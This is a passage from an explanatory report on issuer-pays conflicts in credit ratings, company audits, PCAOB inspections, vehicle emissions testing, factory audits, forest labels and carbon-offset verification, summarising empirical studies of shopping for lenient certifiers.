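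The SEC sent its study to Congress in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following May, as Chapman and Cutler recount. In the study, the SEC warned that issuers could still shop for additional ratings to publish beside the assigned one, and that some agencies might refuse to take part. The first objection is only partly convincing, because investors would always have had one rating from an agency that the issuer did not choose.

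An SEC advisory committee reconsidered assignment in 2019 and 2020 and declined to recommend it. It proposed instead that issuers explain how they choose agencies, that agencies disclose more, and that bondholders vote periodically on whether to keep the agency. The Structured Finance Association's *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations (NRSROs) Play Vital Role in Capital Markets* (2021) supported more disclosure by issuers but called the vote unworkable for complex securities. The association, which represents the securitisation industry, also argued that an assignment board would replace one conflict of interest with another and put a small group's judgement above that of many investors.

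The SEC never adopted the board. Random assignment had good results in Gujarat, but the researchers combined it with back-checks. No comparable trial exists for credit ratings.

### Replacing ratings with commissioned estimates

US insurance regulators did take the choice of who assesses mortgage securities away from issuers for one purpose, setting insurers' capital requirements. In 2009, rating agencies were downgrading these securities so fast that the requirements, which depended on ratings, were about to quadruple. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates state regulators, stopped using ratings for these securities and instead paid two investment firms, Pimco and BlackRock, to estimate the losses on each one.

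Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, found that these estimates contained some new information but predicted defaults no better than ratings did. They found no sign that Pimco or BlackRock exploited the role in their own trading. The comparison is a poor test of catering because most of the securities were years old and the agencies had already downgraded many of them. Independent estimates might have outperformed ratings in 2006, when banks were still shopping for ratings on new deals.

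The new capital formula did more damage than the choice of estimator. It required an insurer to hold capital roughly equal to a bond's expected loss minus any loss the insurer had already recorded. Suppose a bond with a face value of $100 has a 5 per cent chance of paying nothing, so its expected loss is $5. An insurer that values the bond at $100 needs $5 of capital, but one that values it at $95 needs almost none, even though it could still lose the whole $95.

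By 2012, the formula required $3.7 billion of capital for mortgage securities, compared with $19.4 billion under the old rules. Insurers responded by taking more risk. The investment-grade share of their purchases of new commercial mortgage securities fell from 92.5 per cent in the two years before the change to 47 per cent in the two years after. Their purchases of corporate bonds, which the reform did not affect, hardly changed.

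The effect lasted. *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2020) reports that securities below investment grade made up 22 per cent of insurers' mortgage securities in 2009 and 34 per cent in 2015. Among their other bonds, the share stayed at about 5 per cent. Most of the increase came from insurers keeping downgraded securities they would once have sold. Life insurers became more likely to sell a security when an estimate moved it into a higher capital category, so the capital rules influenced their decisions.

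Becker and colleagues suggest that regulators may have given in to the industry, or may have wanted to prevent a wave of forced sales. Either motive supports the Structured Finance Association's point that public bodies have conflicts of interest too. An emergency could justify temporary relief, but not the same leniency towards securities that insurers had not yet bought.

### Private credit and unpublished ratings

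The NAIC continued to use ratings for insurers' other bonds, including those connected with private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and other non-bank lenders make directly to companies. These bonds may have only a private letter rating, which the rating agency gives to the borrower and selected investors but does not publish.

A generous rating lowers the insurer's capital charge, as it did for the bonds in Fazeli's study. The borrower wants cheap credit, so neither has much reason to complain about a rating that is too high. A small agency that depends on a few lenders for its income would find it especially hard to give them a lower rating than they want.

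Unpublished ratings also weaken Mandel's case for letting issuers pay, because outsiders cannot check the agency's record. Regulators who can see the ratings therefore have to do more of the checking.

The NAIC says that state regulators have raised capital charges for riskier assets and now require insurers to disclose more about complex holdings and investments in affiliated companies. Proposals in 2026 include a more structured regime for private letter ratings, according to Insurance Business' *Global capital revamp puts complex assets and FundedRe in regulators' sights*. S&P Global, the rating agency's parent company, reported that the US Treasury and state insurance commissioners agreed in May 2026 to keep discussing these ratings.

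The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) argues against treating private credit as a special threat. It found that insurers with more private debt were not financially weaker than others, and that those that increased their holdings did not have a higher estimated risk of insolvency. These findings do not show whether the ratings are accurate, because an insurer can stay sound while holding some overrated loans. An overrated loan also looks no different from a good one until the borrower stops paying. S&P Global reported that defaults in private credit were rising.

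## Statistical studies of company audits

Unlike a bond issuer shopping for ratings, a company normally has only one auditor at a time. A manager who wants a more favorable opinion has to replace the auditor or threaten to, and listed US companies must announce any change of auditor. Researchers can therefore search thousands of these changes for signs of shopping.

### Opinions, managers and the audit committee

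An auditor checks a company's accounts and states whether they present its finances fairly. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, sorted 19,273 audit opinions on US companies from 1996 to 1998. About 93 per cent were favourable. Another 6 per cent contained a going-concern warning, meaning the auditor doubted whether the company could stay in business. In only 24 cases did the auditor object to part of the accounts or lack the evidence to approve them. Auditors of larger US companies now also give an opinion on internal controls, the company's procedures for preventing errors and fraud in its accounts.

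An unfavourable audit opinion can lower the share price, make it harder to raise money and lead to managers losing their bonuses or jobs. Shareholders would rather be warned, so an audit committee, a small group of the company's directors, acts for them. US courts hold committee members to a higher standard of care than other outside directors. The committee has formally chosen the auditor since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but the company pays the fee, so the arrangement is still issuer-pays.

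### How to detect an opinion that nobody gave

Early US studies compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first. The new opinions were generally no better, so researchers concluded that opinion-shopping did not work. *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) instead compared the new auditor's opinion with the one the old auditor would have given that year. Suppose 100 struggling companies dismiss their auditors, who gave 40 of them a warning last year. The companies' finances have since worsened, and the old auditors would have warned 60 of them this year. The new auditors warn 45. Switching has spared 15 companies a warning, but the earlier method would show only that warnings rose from 40 to 45.

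Nobody observes the 60, so Lennox estimated it with the help of companies that kept their auditors. The method has three steps:

1. Build a statistical model that predicts unfavourable opinions from last year's opinion, the company's finances and whether the auditor is new. The model lets new and existing auditors react differently to the same facts.
2. Use the model to calculate two probabilities of an unfavourable opinion for every company, one if it keeps its auditor and one if it switches.
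3. Test whether companies tend to dismiss their auditor when the first probability is higher than the second, after allowing for other reasons to switch, such as rapid growth or financial trouble.

Shopping for a lenient auditor can also mean keeping the current one, as the American Accounting Association points out. A company with a 60 per cent chance of a warning from its current auditor and a 45 per cent chance from a new one is less likely to get a warning if it switches. If those chances are 20 and 30 per cent, staying is the better choice for the company.

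Lennox found opinion shopping in Britain, then applied the method to the United States, where companies had to disclose disagreements with a departing auditor. Lennox estimated that shopping motivated 17 per cent of the 828 dismissals in the US data, or about 140, which is less than 1 per cent of all audits in the sample. The dismissals motivated by shopping came later in the reporting period than the others, when managers had a better idea of the coming opinion and a new auditor had less time to find problems.

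Audit committees were more likely to oppose these dismissals, but companies went ahead with some anyway. Independent members were then more likely to leave the committee, because managers removed them or because they wanted no part in the decision. Archambeault and DeZoort (2001) found in *Auditor Opinion Shopping and the Audit Committee* that companies with suspicious auditor changes had smaller audit committees than other companies that changed auditors. Both studies predate the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which gave audit committees more power.

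The method depends on how well the model captures a company's condition. If managers know a recovery is coming that the accounts don't yet show, they may have a fair reason to leave a pessimistic auditor, yet the model could count this as shopping. The method also cannot show whether the new auditor was giving the client the opinion it wanted or honestly disagreed with the old auditor. The same ambiguity arises in Chen, Francis and Hou (2017). *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* found that US companies avoided going-concern warnings by moving to another office of the same audit firm, so a firm's name does not guarantee that its offices are equally strict.

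Managers can also shop for an auditor who will accept doubtful accounting. DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018) found that companies that switched auditors were able to find ones that allowed self-serving changes to accounting estimates. The resulting favourable opinion may then look normal.

### Does local competition make shopping easier?

In *Internal control opinion shopping and audit market competition*, Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016) applied a similar approach to opinions on internal controls. Their data covered 11,361 company-years from 2005 to 2011, according to NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society. Companies successfully shopped for clean opinions, mainly where auditors competed strongly for clients. Among companies that dismissed their auditors, shopping was more likely when the dismissal came late in the reporting period. Shopping persisted even though a reform had already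 given audit committees the legal power to hire auditors.

In an earlier study, *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?*, Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013) compared US cities and found that companies had to correct their published accounts more often where auditors competed more. Corrections are a useful measure of audit quality because they show that the audited accounts were wrong. The result suggests that more choice of auditor can lower audit quality, although regulators had worried that companies had too few large audit firms to choose from.

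The two studies fit Becker and Milbourn's finding that ratings became less informative as Fitch grew. They also share its weakness, because cities with many competing auditors may have riskier companies, or companies whose accounts are harder to check. Controlling for company size and finances reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

### Large clients and consulting fees

If fees influence auditors' judgement, auditors should be most lenient with the clients that pay them most. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2001) tested this at the level of the local office, because a client that is minor to a global firm can be vital to the partners in one city. It found no sign that the five largest audit firms favoured an office's bigger clients, and they treated these clients more strictly. Reynolds and Francis suggest that a large client's failure brings bigger lawsuits and more damage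 to the auditor's reputation, and that these risks outweigh the extra fees.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied financially distressed companies that bought services such as consulting from their auditors. Auditors were no less likely to give a going-concern warning to companies that paid more for these services or paid higher fees overall. The researchers too attribute this to auditors' concern for their reputation and the threat of lawsuits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has since banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, so US researchers can no longer repeat the test under the same conditions.

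Later evidence is less clear. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors issued fewer but more accurate going-concern warnings as their fees for other services rose. Consulting for a company may help an auditor judge whether it will survive. But accuracy can be misleading here. Most distressed companies survive the following year, so an auditor who issued no warnings would still be right about most of them.

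These results are compatible with the shopping studies, because auditors can be strict with important clients on average while a few companies find a slightly more lenient auditor. According to the American Accounting Association, a study of about 3,560 distressed US companies found that careful decisions about keeping or replacing an auditor helped the companies avoid going-concern warnings. An auditor may refuse to change its opinion for a large fee and still lose the client to another audit firm that sincerely sees less risk.

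### Forcing companies to change auditors

Rotation rules limit how long a company can keep the same auditor. Since 2016, the European Union has required most listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though countries can allow longer terms in some circumstances. The United States requires only that the lead partner change every five years.

Italy introduced rotation much earlier, in 1975. A company appointed its auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice before it had to change audit firms. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a forced change than in later years. New auditors also charged less than usual in their first year, even though they worked longer hours.

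Another Italian study, by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), found that auditors were strictest in their third and final term. This may be because they knew the company well by then, or because they could not be reappointed and so had less reason to please it. Rotation may improve the last years of an appointment by removing the hope of renewal, but lead to more mistakes in the first years. A single long term that the company cannot renew or end early would remove that hope from the start and require fewer changes of auditor.

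### What public inspection changed

Until the early 2000s, US audit firms reviewed each other's work. In *The credibility of self-regulation*, Hilary and Lennox (2005) found that these reviews were credible, contrary to critics' claims, since firms gained clients after good reviews and lost them after bad ones. At least some companies therefore wanted a careful auditor, as Lerner and Tirole's model predicts when investors care about quality.

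After the Enron scandal, Congress replaced these reviews with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the SEC oversees. The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and other firms with listed clients at least every three years, and it must publish a report on each inspection.

DeFond and Lennox studied internal-control opinions for 2010 to 2013 in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* Auditors whose inspections found more faults went on to give more adverse opinions to companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong, even though an adverse opinion makes the client more likely to dismiss the auditor. Auditors have argued that some of the faults inspectors find are only missing paperwork, but if so, inspections should have little effect on the opinions.

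The PCAOB is supposed to inspect foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, but for years some governments did not let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors in countries that allowed inspections gave more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in internal controls than auditors in countries that did not. Clients chose and paid the auditors in both groups, so the difference suggests that outside inspection can improve audits without changing who pays. The two groups of countries may differ in other ways, but the finding is consistent with signs from Gujarat that back-checks made auditors more accurate even when plants still hired them.

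### The latest inspection results

The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. For the Big Four firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC), this share was 26 per cent in the inspections of 2022 and 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives the 2025 rates for each firm:

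| Audit firm | Inspected audits with serious deficiencies, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Deloitte | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 5% |
| PwC | 9% |
| KPMG | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 33% |
| BDO | 34% |

Smaller audit firms tend to do worse in inspections. Across all firms, inspectors found problems in 39 per cent of the audits they examined in 2024, down from nearly half in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). In a separate programme for audits of brokerage firms, inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the audits they chose in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

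An audit can have a deficiency even when the company's accounts are right. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes one audit in which Deloitte used too small a sample in part of its revenue testing. Deloitte also did not test any of the company's controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record revenue in some business units, but those prices may still have been right.

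The rates also do not apply to audits in general. Of the 64 Deloitte audits that the PCAOB examined, inspectors chose 48 because they looked risky and 12 at random, while a specialist team chose four to study particular topics. Inspectors read only part of each audit. All three deficient audits came from the risky group. That none of the 12 random audits was found deficient is encouraging but weak evidence, because if one in ten of Deloitte's audits were deficient, a random sample of 12 would still include no deficient audits 28 per cent of the time. The PCAOB warns against comparing results across years or firms, because the mix of audits changes.

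George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved so much in one year. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent, and that a fall from 20 to 8 per cent would happen by chance only once in 14,000 times. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37 to 5 per cent in two years. Audit firms can ask the board to change a draft report and then appeal to the SEC, all in private. The PCAOB dated its four reports the same day in 2025 but up to nine weeks apart in 2026, which might mean that some firms challenged their findings.

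Kramer admits to speculating that the regulator became more lenient with the largest firms. The Big Four had already improved in the 2024 inspections, and in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, credits the latest results to progress on earlier faults. The high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton show that inspectors still report many problems, but they don't rule out more lenient treatment of the largest firms.

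### A regulator under pressure

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB in a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the SEC's apparent request, and the SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. Canadian Accountant reports that the board's budget fell by 9 per cent and its staff by about 5 per cent. The board brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its fines halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

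The PCAOB also faces a constitutional challenge from accountants who risk expulsion from the profession and fines of more than $1 million each. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *John Doe v. PCAOB Plaintiffs Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) argues, among other things, that the board's disciplinary process denies accountants a jury trial. The Justice Department defended the board in December 2025. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) explains that an appeals court ruled in June 2026 that one accountant could not sue anonymously. The ruling did not decide the constitutional questions.

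The PCAOB's new leaders want to change how it inspects audit firms. In *Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at Forum for Auditors of Small Businesses*, Logothetis proposes to concentrate on each firm's own system of quality control and use reviews of individual audits mainly to confirm that the system works. Another PCAOB speech, *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, cautions that the individual reviews may have done the most to improve audits. The board has also proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In November 2026 it approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

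### Why auditors resist their clients when they do

Auditors have had more to fear from a wrong opinion than rating agencies have, because investors could sue auditors over misleading accounts when rating agencies usually escaped lawsuits. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, a study of Chinese companies that shopped among partners within audit firms, gives the low risk of lawsuits in China as one reason audit firms might tolerate the practice. In *Opinion-shopping*, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022) found no shopping among partners in Spain, although companies there did shop by changing audit firms.

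Auditors are also easier to catch when they miss signs that a company is in trouble than when they give a wrong opinion on its internal controls. If a company collapses months after a clean opinion, investors ask what the auditor knew. A wrong opinion on internal controls may never be discovered if no error follows, which could be one reason companies manage to shop for those opinions. Inspectors can catch some of these wrong opinions because they examine an auditor's work before anything has gone wrong.

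US auditors face lawsuits, inspections, public disclosure of auditor changes and independent audit committees together, so these studies cannot show how much each contributes. The most direct evidence for any one of these safeguards is for inspection, and it comes from the studies of inspected firms and foreign auditors. The cuts at the PCAOB may provide a further test. If corrections to company accounts become more common while inspection results keep improving, the inspections have probably become too lenient.

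## Studies of product inspections, factory audits and sustainability labels

Most American states that require vehicle emissions tests leave them to licensed private garages, which drivers choose and pay. A driver can go to a different garage for every test, whereas a company may keep the same auditor for decades. Environmental groups warned early on that garages hoping to keep their customers would not fully enforce the rules. The tests now provide some of the best evidence on competition between certifiers, because thousands of rival garages carry out millions of nearly identical inspections.

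### Competition between New York garages

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 New York garages and other test stations from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price, but they could attract customers by passing more cars. The test fee was far less than a loyal customer might spend on repairs. For example, servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, and garages typically kept about half of such bills as gross profit.

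The test reads the car's onboard computer, which records faults that could raise emissions. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the fault records just before the test, but this also resets the computer's self-checks, which take a substantial drive to complete. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two incomplete checks, while newer cars were allowed only one, which made this kind of cheating much harder.

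Bennett and colleagues could not retest the cars, so they inferred leniency from pass rates. They compared cars of the same make and model, allowing for age, mileage and area, and checked whether garages with more rivals within 0.2 miles passed more of them. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7 per cent of cars failed, this is equivalent to turning about one failure in 80 into a pass.

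| Cars or garages compared | Change in pass rate for each extra rival nearby |
|---|---|
| All | +0.09 points |
| Cars from 1996–2000 (easier to cheat for) | +0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 or later (harder to cheat for) | About zero |
| Established garages | +0.07 points |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 points |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 points |
| Luxury cars | About zero |
| Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles | No increase |

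Of the garages, 442 belonged to organisations such as police forces and utilities and tested only their own vehicles, so they had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbouring garages, which is evidence against the possibility that nearby garages teach each other how to get cars through the test. Luxury cars also fit the explanation that garages pass cars to keep customers, because their owners were less likely to switch garages.

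The best evidence that garages were cheating is that competition had an effect on older cars but almost none on newer ones. Older cars fail more often, which leaves more room for leniency, but that would not explain why the effect nearly disappears for newer cars. A slightly stricter technical rule seems to have removed most of the opportunity to compete by cheating, even though drivers still chose and paid the garage.

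New garages responded to competition most strongly. They could not offer a low introductory price, and 40 per cent of them closed within a year. They needed a reputation for passing cars, rather than the reputation for accuracy that economists often expect a new certifier to build. A failed test made a driver 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

Nearby competition accounts for only a small part of the leniency. Bennett and colleagues cite studies from California, Mexico and New York which estimate that garages fraudulently pass 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should fail. A garage with no rival within two blocks may have several within a short drive, so their study probably understates the effect of competition. But even a garage with few rivals has reason to please its customers if they can go elsewhere.

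Official checks did not stop the practice. In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, at least one for every garage, and it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 as a result of audits and complaints. Tightening the standard also had less effect than it should have. *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, a 2012 study of an emissions policy change, found that more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the limits became stricter, and that legitimate repairs could not explain the improvement.

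### What California's roadside tests revealed

To check on private inspections, California officials tested about 2,500 randomly chosen vehicles a year at the roadside, with no penalty for drivers whose cars failed. Hubbard (1998) studied how private inspectors helped vehicles pass in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*. Their help cut the share of vehicles that failed from about 40 to about 20 per cent, according to Hubbard (2001) in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*

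The garages did this even though failing a car could earn them a repair job. More than 90 per cent of cars that failed went back to the same firm for their next inspection, usually on the same day. The garages evidently valued future visits more than an immediate repair job.

The exception was late-model cars inspected at new-car dealers. These cars failed as often as in the official tests. Warranties covered their emissions repairs, so their owners had little reason to want a lenient inspector. The dealers could also expect to do the repairs, so this comparison does not show whether the owners' interest or the dealers' explains the result.

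Chains such as Sears and Pep Boys failed more cars than independent garages did, and garages with more inspectors failed more than those with fewer. Hubbard attributes this to individual inspectors at large firms gaining less from a customer's loyalty. How a firm shares the rewards of pleasing its clients may therefore affect its strictness, even if clients pay the fee at every firm.

Drivers were 30 per cent more likely to choose a garage where their car had passed than one where it had failed. Hubbard estimated that failing one more vehicle a month would eventually cost a garage $97.69 in monthly inspection revenue and $46.71 in profit. *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, an earlier working paper, put the loss for an independent garage at 5.6 inspections a month. Drivers also tended to avoid garages with high failure rates, although regulators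 had prevented anyone from publishing those rates. Some drivers must have learned from other people's experience which garages were lenient, much as clients do in Frenkel's model.

Sweden tried to design its car inspection market to avoid this problem, but Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, still found more leniency where competition was stronger. They studied 22.5 million roadworthiness tests from 2010 to 2015. These tests cover safety as well as pollution, so one might have expected some drivers to want an honest result.

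New York State accepts a pass from any licensed garage, unlike the wary buyers in Lerner and Tirole's model, so a pass from a strict garage is worth no more to a car owner than one from a lenient garage. People who breathe the exhaust have no say in the choice of garage.

### Who pays for factory audits, and who carries them out

A clothing brand has more reason to want a strict inspection, because dangerous conditions at a supplier can damage its reputation. Many brands hire social auditors, who check factories for problems such as child labour, unpaid wages and fire hazards. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

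The researchers compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain their results. They also allowed for the number of earlier audits, since factories tend to fix problems after each one. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| Factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
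| At least one auditor had visited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| Best-trained auditor had taken seven more courses | About 1 more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | Nearly 0.5 more |
| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more, but possibly due to chance |

Auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid. That difference is much smaller than the misreporting in Gujarat, perhaps because the brand usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay. So the auditing company still had to satisfy the brand. The result is better evidence about payment than about full issuer-pays arrangements, in which the factory also chooses the auditor.

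The brands did not decide at random who would pay. If they asked factories to pay once conditions had improved, the audits those factories paid for would report fewer violations even if the auditors were not lenient. People at the auditing company told the researchers that neither a factory's violations nor its rate of improvement determined who paid, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

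The results on training are harder to attribute to such choices, because the company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, with at least one qualified lead auditor on each team. Extra courses, in subjects such as labour law and detecting falsified payrolls, led to more reported violations, but a graduate degree made no detectable difference. Auditors also reported more violations as they gained experience, though by less each year, and the estimates imply a peak after roughly nine years. Experienced auditors may stop recording minor faults because they trust their own judgement about which ones matter.

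A returning auditor reported 4 per cent fewer violations than a new one. This supports rotating auditors, but the Italian study of forced changes found that accounts were of lower quality in a new auditor's first years. A new auditor may need less time to understand a factory than a large company's accounts, so the benefit of a fresh view may outweigh the loss of experience sooner. Short and colleagues recommend rotating individual auditors, which does not require changing the auditing company.

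The differences between male and female audit teams have no obvious connection to fees. Most factory workers were women, and social auditors told the researchers that these workers spoke more openly to female auditors. A brand that removed every financial conflict of interest could still receive a poor-quality report because workers would not confide in the auditors.

No one repeated these audits to check their accuracy, so a longer list of violations could come from a more careful auditor or just a fussier one. Counting violations also gives a locked exit the same weight as inadequate first-aid supplies, although locked exits contributed to the deaths of hundreds of workers in a Pakistani factory fire in 2012.

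### Rival forest labels

Auditors compete to check producers under each sustainability label, and standard-setters also compete to persuade producers to adopt their labels. A label can therefore have a strong standard but weak auditing, or a weak standard that honest auditors enforce exactly as written.

Forest certification is the best-known example of competing standards. After governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the 1992 Rio summit, environmental groups turned to labels, as Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007) recount in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, gave environmental and social groups a formal role in setting its standard. The American timber industry soon started its own programme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). European forest owners launched another rival,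 now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), in 1999.

*Comparing forest certification schemes* (Overdevest, 2010) found that the timber industry's programme, the SFI, had moved towards the FSC's requirements, even though companies might have been expected to choose the less demanding label and force the FSC to lower its own. The SFI at first relied largely on companies' own reports, but later added independent audits and gave control of its standard to a separate organisation. It had to improve to remain acceptable to buyers, because environmental groups had published comparisons unfavourable to it and pressed large retailers to prefer the FSC.

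Standards can be hard to compare fairly. One may require loggers to leave a strip of trees of a fixed width along every stream, while another requires only a plan to protect the water. McDermott, Cashore and Noah (2008), in *Differences that 'matter'?*, developed a way to compare both the type of rule and how demanding it is. They note that competition between labels had created demand for such comparisons.

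Overdevest's evidence supports the case for competition under particular conditions. The FSC provided a demanding benchmark, outsiders could read the rival standards, and campaigners could threaten retailers' reputations. The evidence concerns written requirements more than the condition of forests. Under both labels, forest owners can choose and pay their auditor, so better standards would not prevent auditors from catering to the owners.

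### When a second label does harm

A weaker label can help the environment by attracting producers that would never have met the stricter standard, but it can also draw producers away from that standard. Fischer and Lyon (2014), in *Competing Environmental Labels*, modelled an environmental group that sets a standard to reduce environmental damage and an industry body that sets one to increase profits. They found that the two labels together could produce smaller environmental benefits than the environmental group's label alone. They assumed error-free labels, so neither shopping nor catering affected this result.

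A simplified example shows why. Suppose 40 of 100 forest owners adopt a strict label that prevents 10 units of damage each, for a total of 400. An industry label then appears that prevents 4 units per owner and costs less to meet. If 35 new owners adopt it and 20 others switch from the strict label, the total rises to 420. If 30 switch instead, it falls to 360:

| Situation | Owners with strict label | Owners with industry label | Damage prevented |
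|---|---|---|---|
| Strict label only | 40 | 0 | 400 |
| Industry label added, 20 owners switch | 20 | 55 | 420 |
| Industry label added, 30 owners switch | 10 | 65 | 360 |

Each newcomer adds 4 units and each owner who switches takes away 6, so the second label helps only if newcomers outnumber switchers by more than 3 to 2. In Fischer and Lyon's full model, each standard-setter can also change its requirements in response to the other. The outcome depends partly on how well buyers can distinguish the labels. If buyers treat every green leaf on a package as equivalent, producers have no reason to keep the stricter label.

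### Carbon offsets: choosing the verifier

Most developers of carbon-offset projects choose and pay their own verifiers. A developer may protect a forest and sell one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide emissions it says the project has prevented. Companies buy these credits to offset their own emissions. A registry such as Verra, the largest, writes the rules and issues the credits. The verifier checks the developer's plan and later its claimed results.

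How much carbon a project saves depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a developer predicts that loggers would have caused 1,000 tonnes of emissions, and actual emissions are 400 tonnes. The project earns 600 credits, one per tonne. If emissions without the project would have been only 500 tonnes, the real saving is 100 tonnes, and 500 of the 600 credits represent no reduction in emissions. Doubling the predicted emissions multiplied the number of credits by six.

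A later inspection cannot measure what loggers would have done to the forest. Carbon Market Watch notes in *Carbon market auditing process inherently flawed, concludes new paper* (2025) that many of a verifier's assessments are qualitative and leave room for biased interpretation. Moore and colleagues found that people's judgements drifted towards their clients' interests under these conditions.

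Researchers can estimate the real emission reductions later by comparing projects with similar places or households without one. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst and colleagues (2024) combined studies of projects that had issued about a fifth of all credits, and estimated that less than 16 per cent of those credits represented real reductions. The share was 11 per cent for efficient cookstoves, 25 per cent for avoided deforestation and 68 per cent for destroying HFC-23, an industrial greenhouse gas.

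Verification does not always work, even when a meter can measure the gas. The estimate for destroying another industrial gas, SF6, was only 16 per cent. Metering the gas does not reveal whether a factory produced more of it to earn credits for destroying it. These estimates also combine the effects of poor rules, false data and lenient verifiers, so they cannot show how much hiring verifiers differently would help.

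### The dispute over 95 projects

Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, argue that verifiers cannot guarantee the integrity of carbon credits while developers select and pay them. They attribute this to verifiers' desire for future business and an unconscious bias towards the client. Almost everyone else also gains from more credits. Developers sell them, buyers get a cheaper way to claim lower emissions, and Verra's fees depend on the number of credits.

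For a longer report, two researchers looked up the verifiers of 95 Verra projects already known to have claimed too many credits. Of the 33 verifiers that Verra approved, 21 had taken part in at least one of 305 audits of these projects, according to the researchers' reply, which REDD-Monitor reprints in *Caveat emptor*. *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (Transparency International U.S., 2025) reports that these 21 make up 64 per cent of the approved verifiers still active in December 2024.

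Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) quotes Giles as calling this evidence of a structural problem. Verra objected in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers had deliberately chosen bad projects, which made up less than 4 per cent of its total. It added that four verifiers had carried out most of the validations with identified problems. Giles and Coglianese replied that they had never presented the sample as typical and wanted to know whether the failures involved only a few verifiers.

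Both counts can be right, since 21 verifiers may have taken part while four did most of the work. The failures were not confined to one or two firms, but that does not show that issuer-pays caused them, because even a careful verifier with hundreds of clients will probably encounter at least one bad project. A better test would compare overstated credits under verifiers that developers chose with those under verifiers that someone else assigned.

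The causes also varied between projects. Verra attributes the cookstove cases to alleged fraud by the former head of C-Quest Capital, a developer, and says it is updating its forest rules. It accepts that verifiers of rice-farming projects performed badly, and suspended four that had worked on 37 of them. It disputes a study by West and colleagues which, by Verra's account, found that only 10 per cent of its forest credits represented real reductions.

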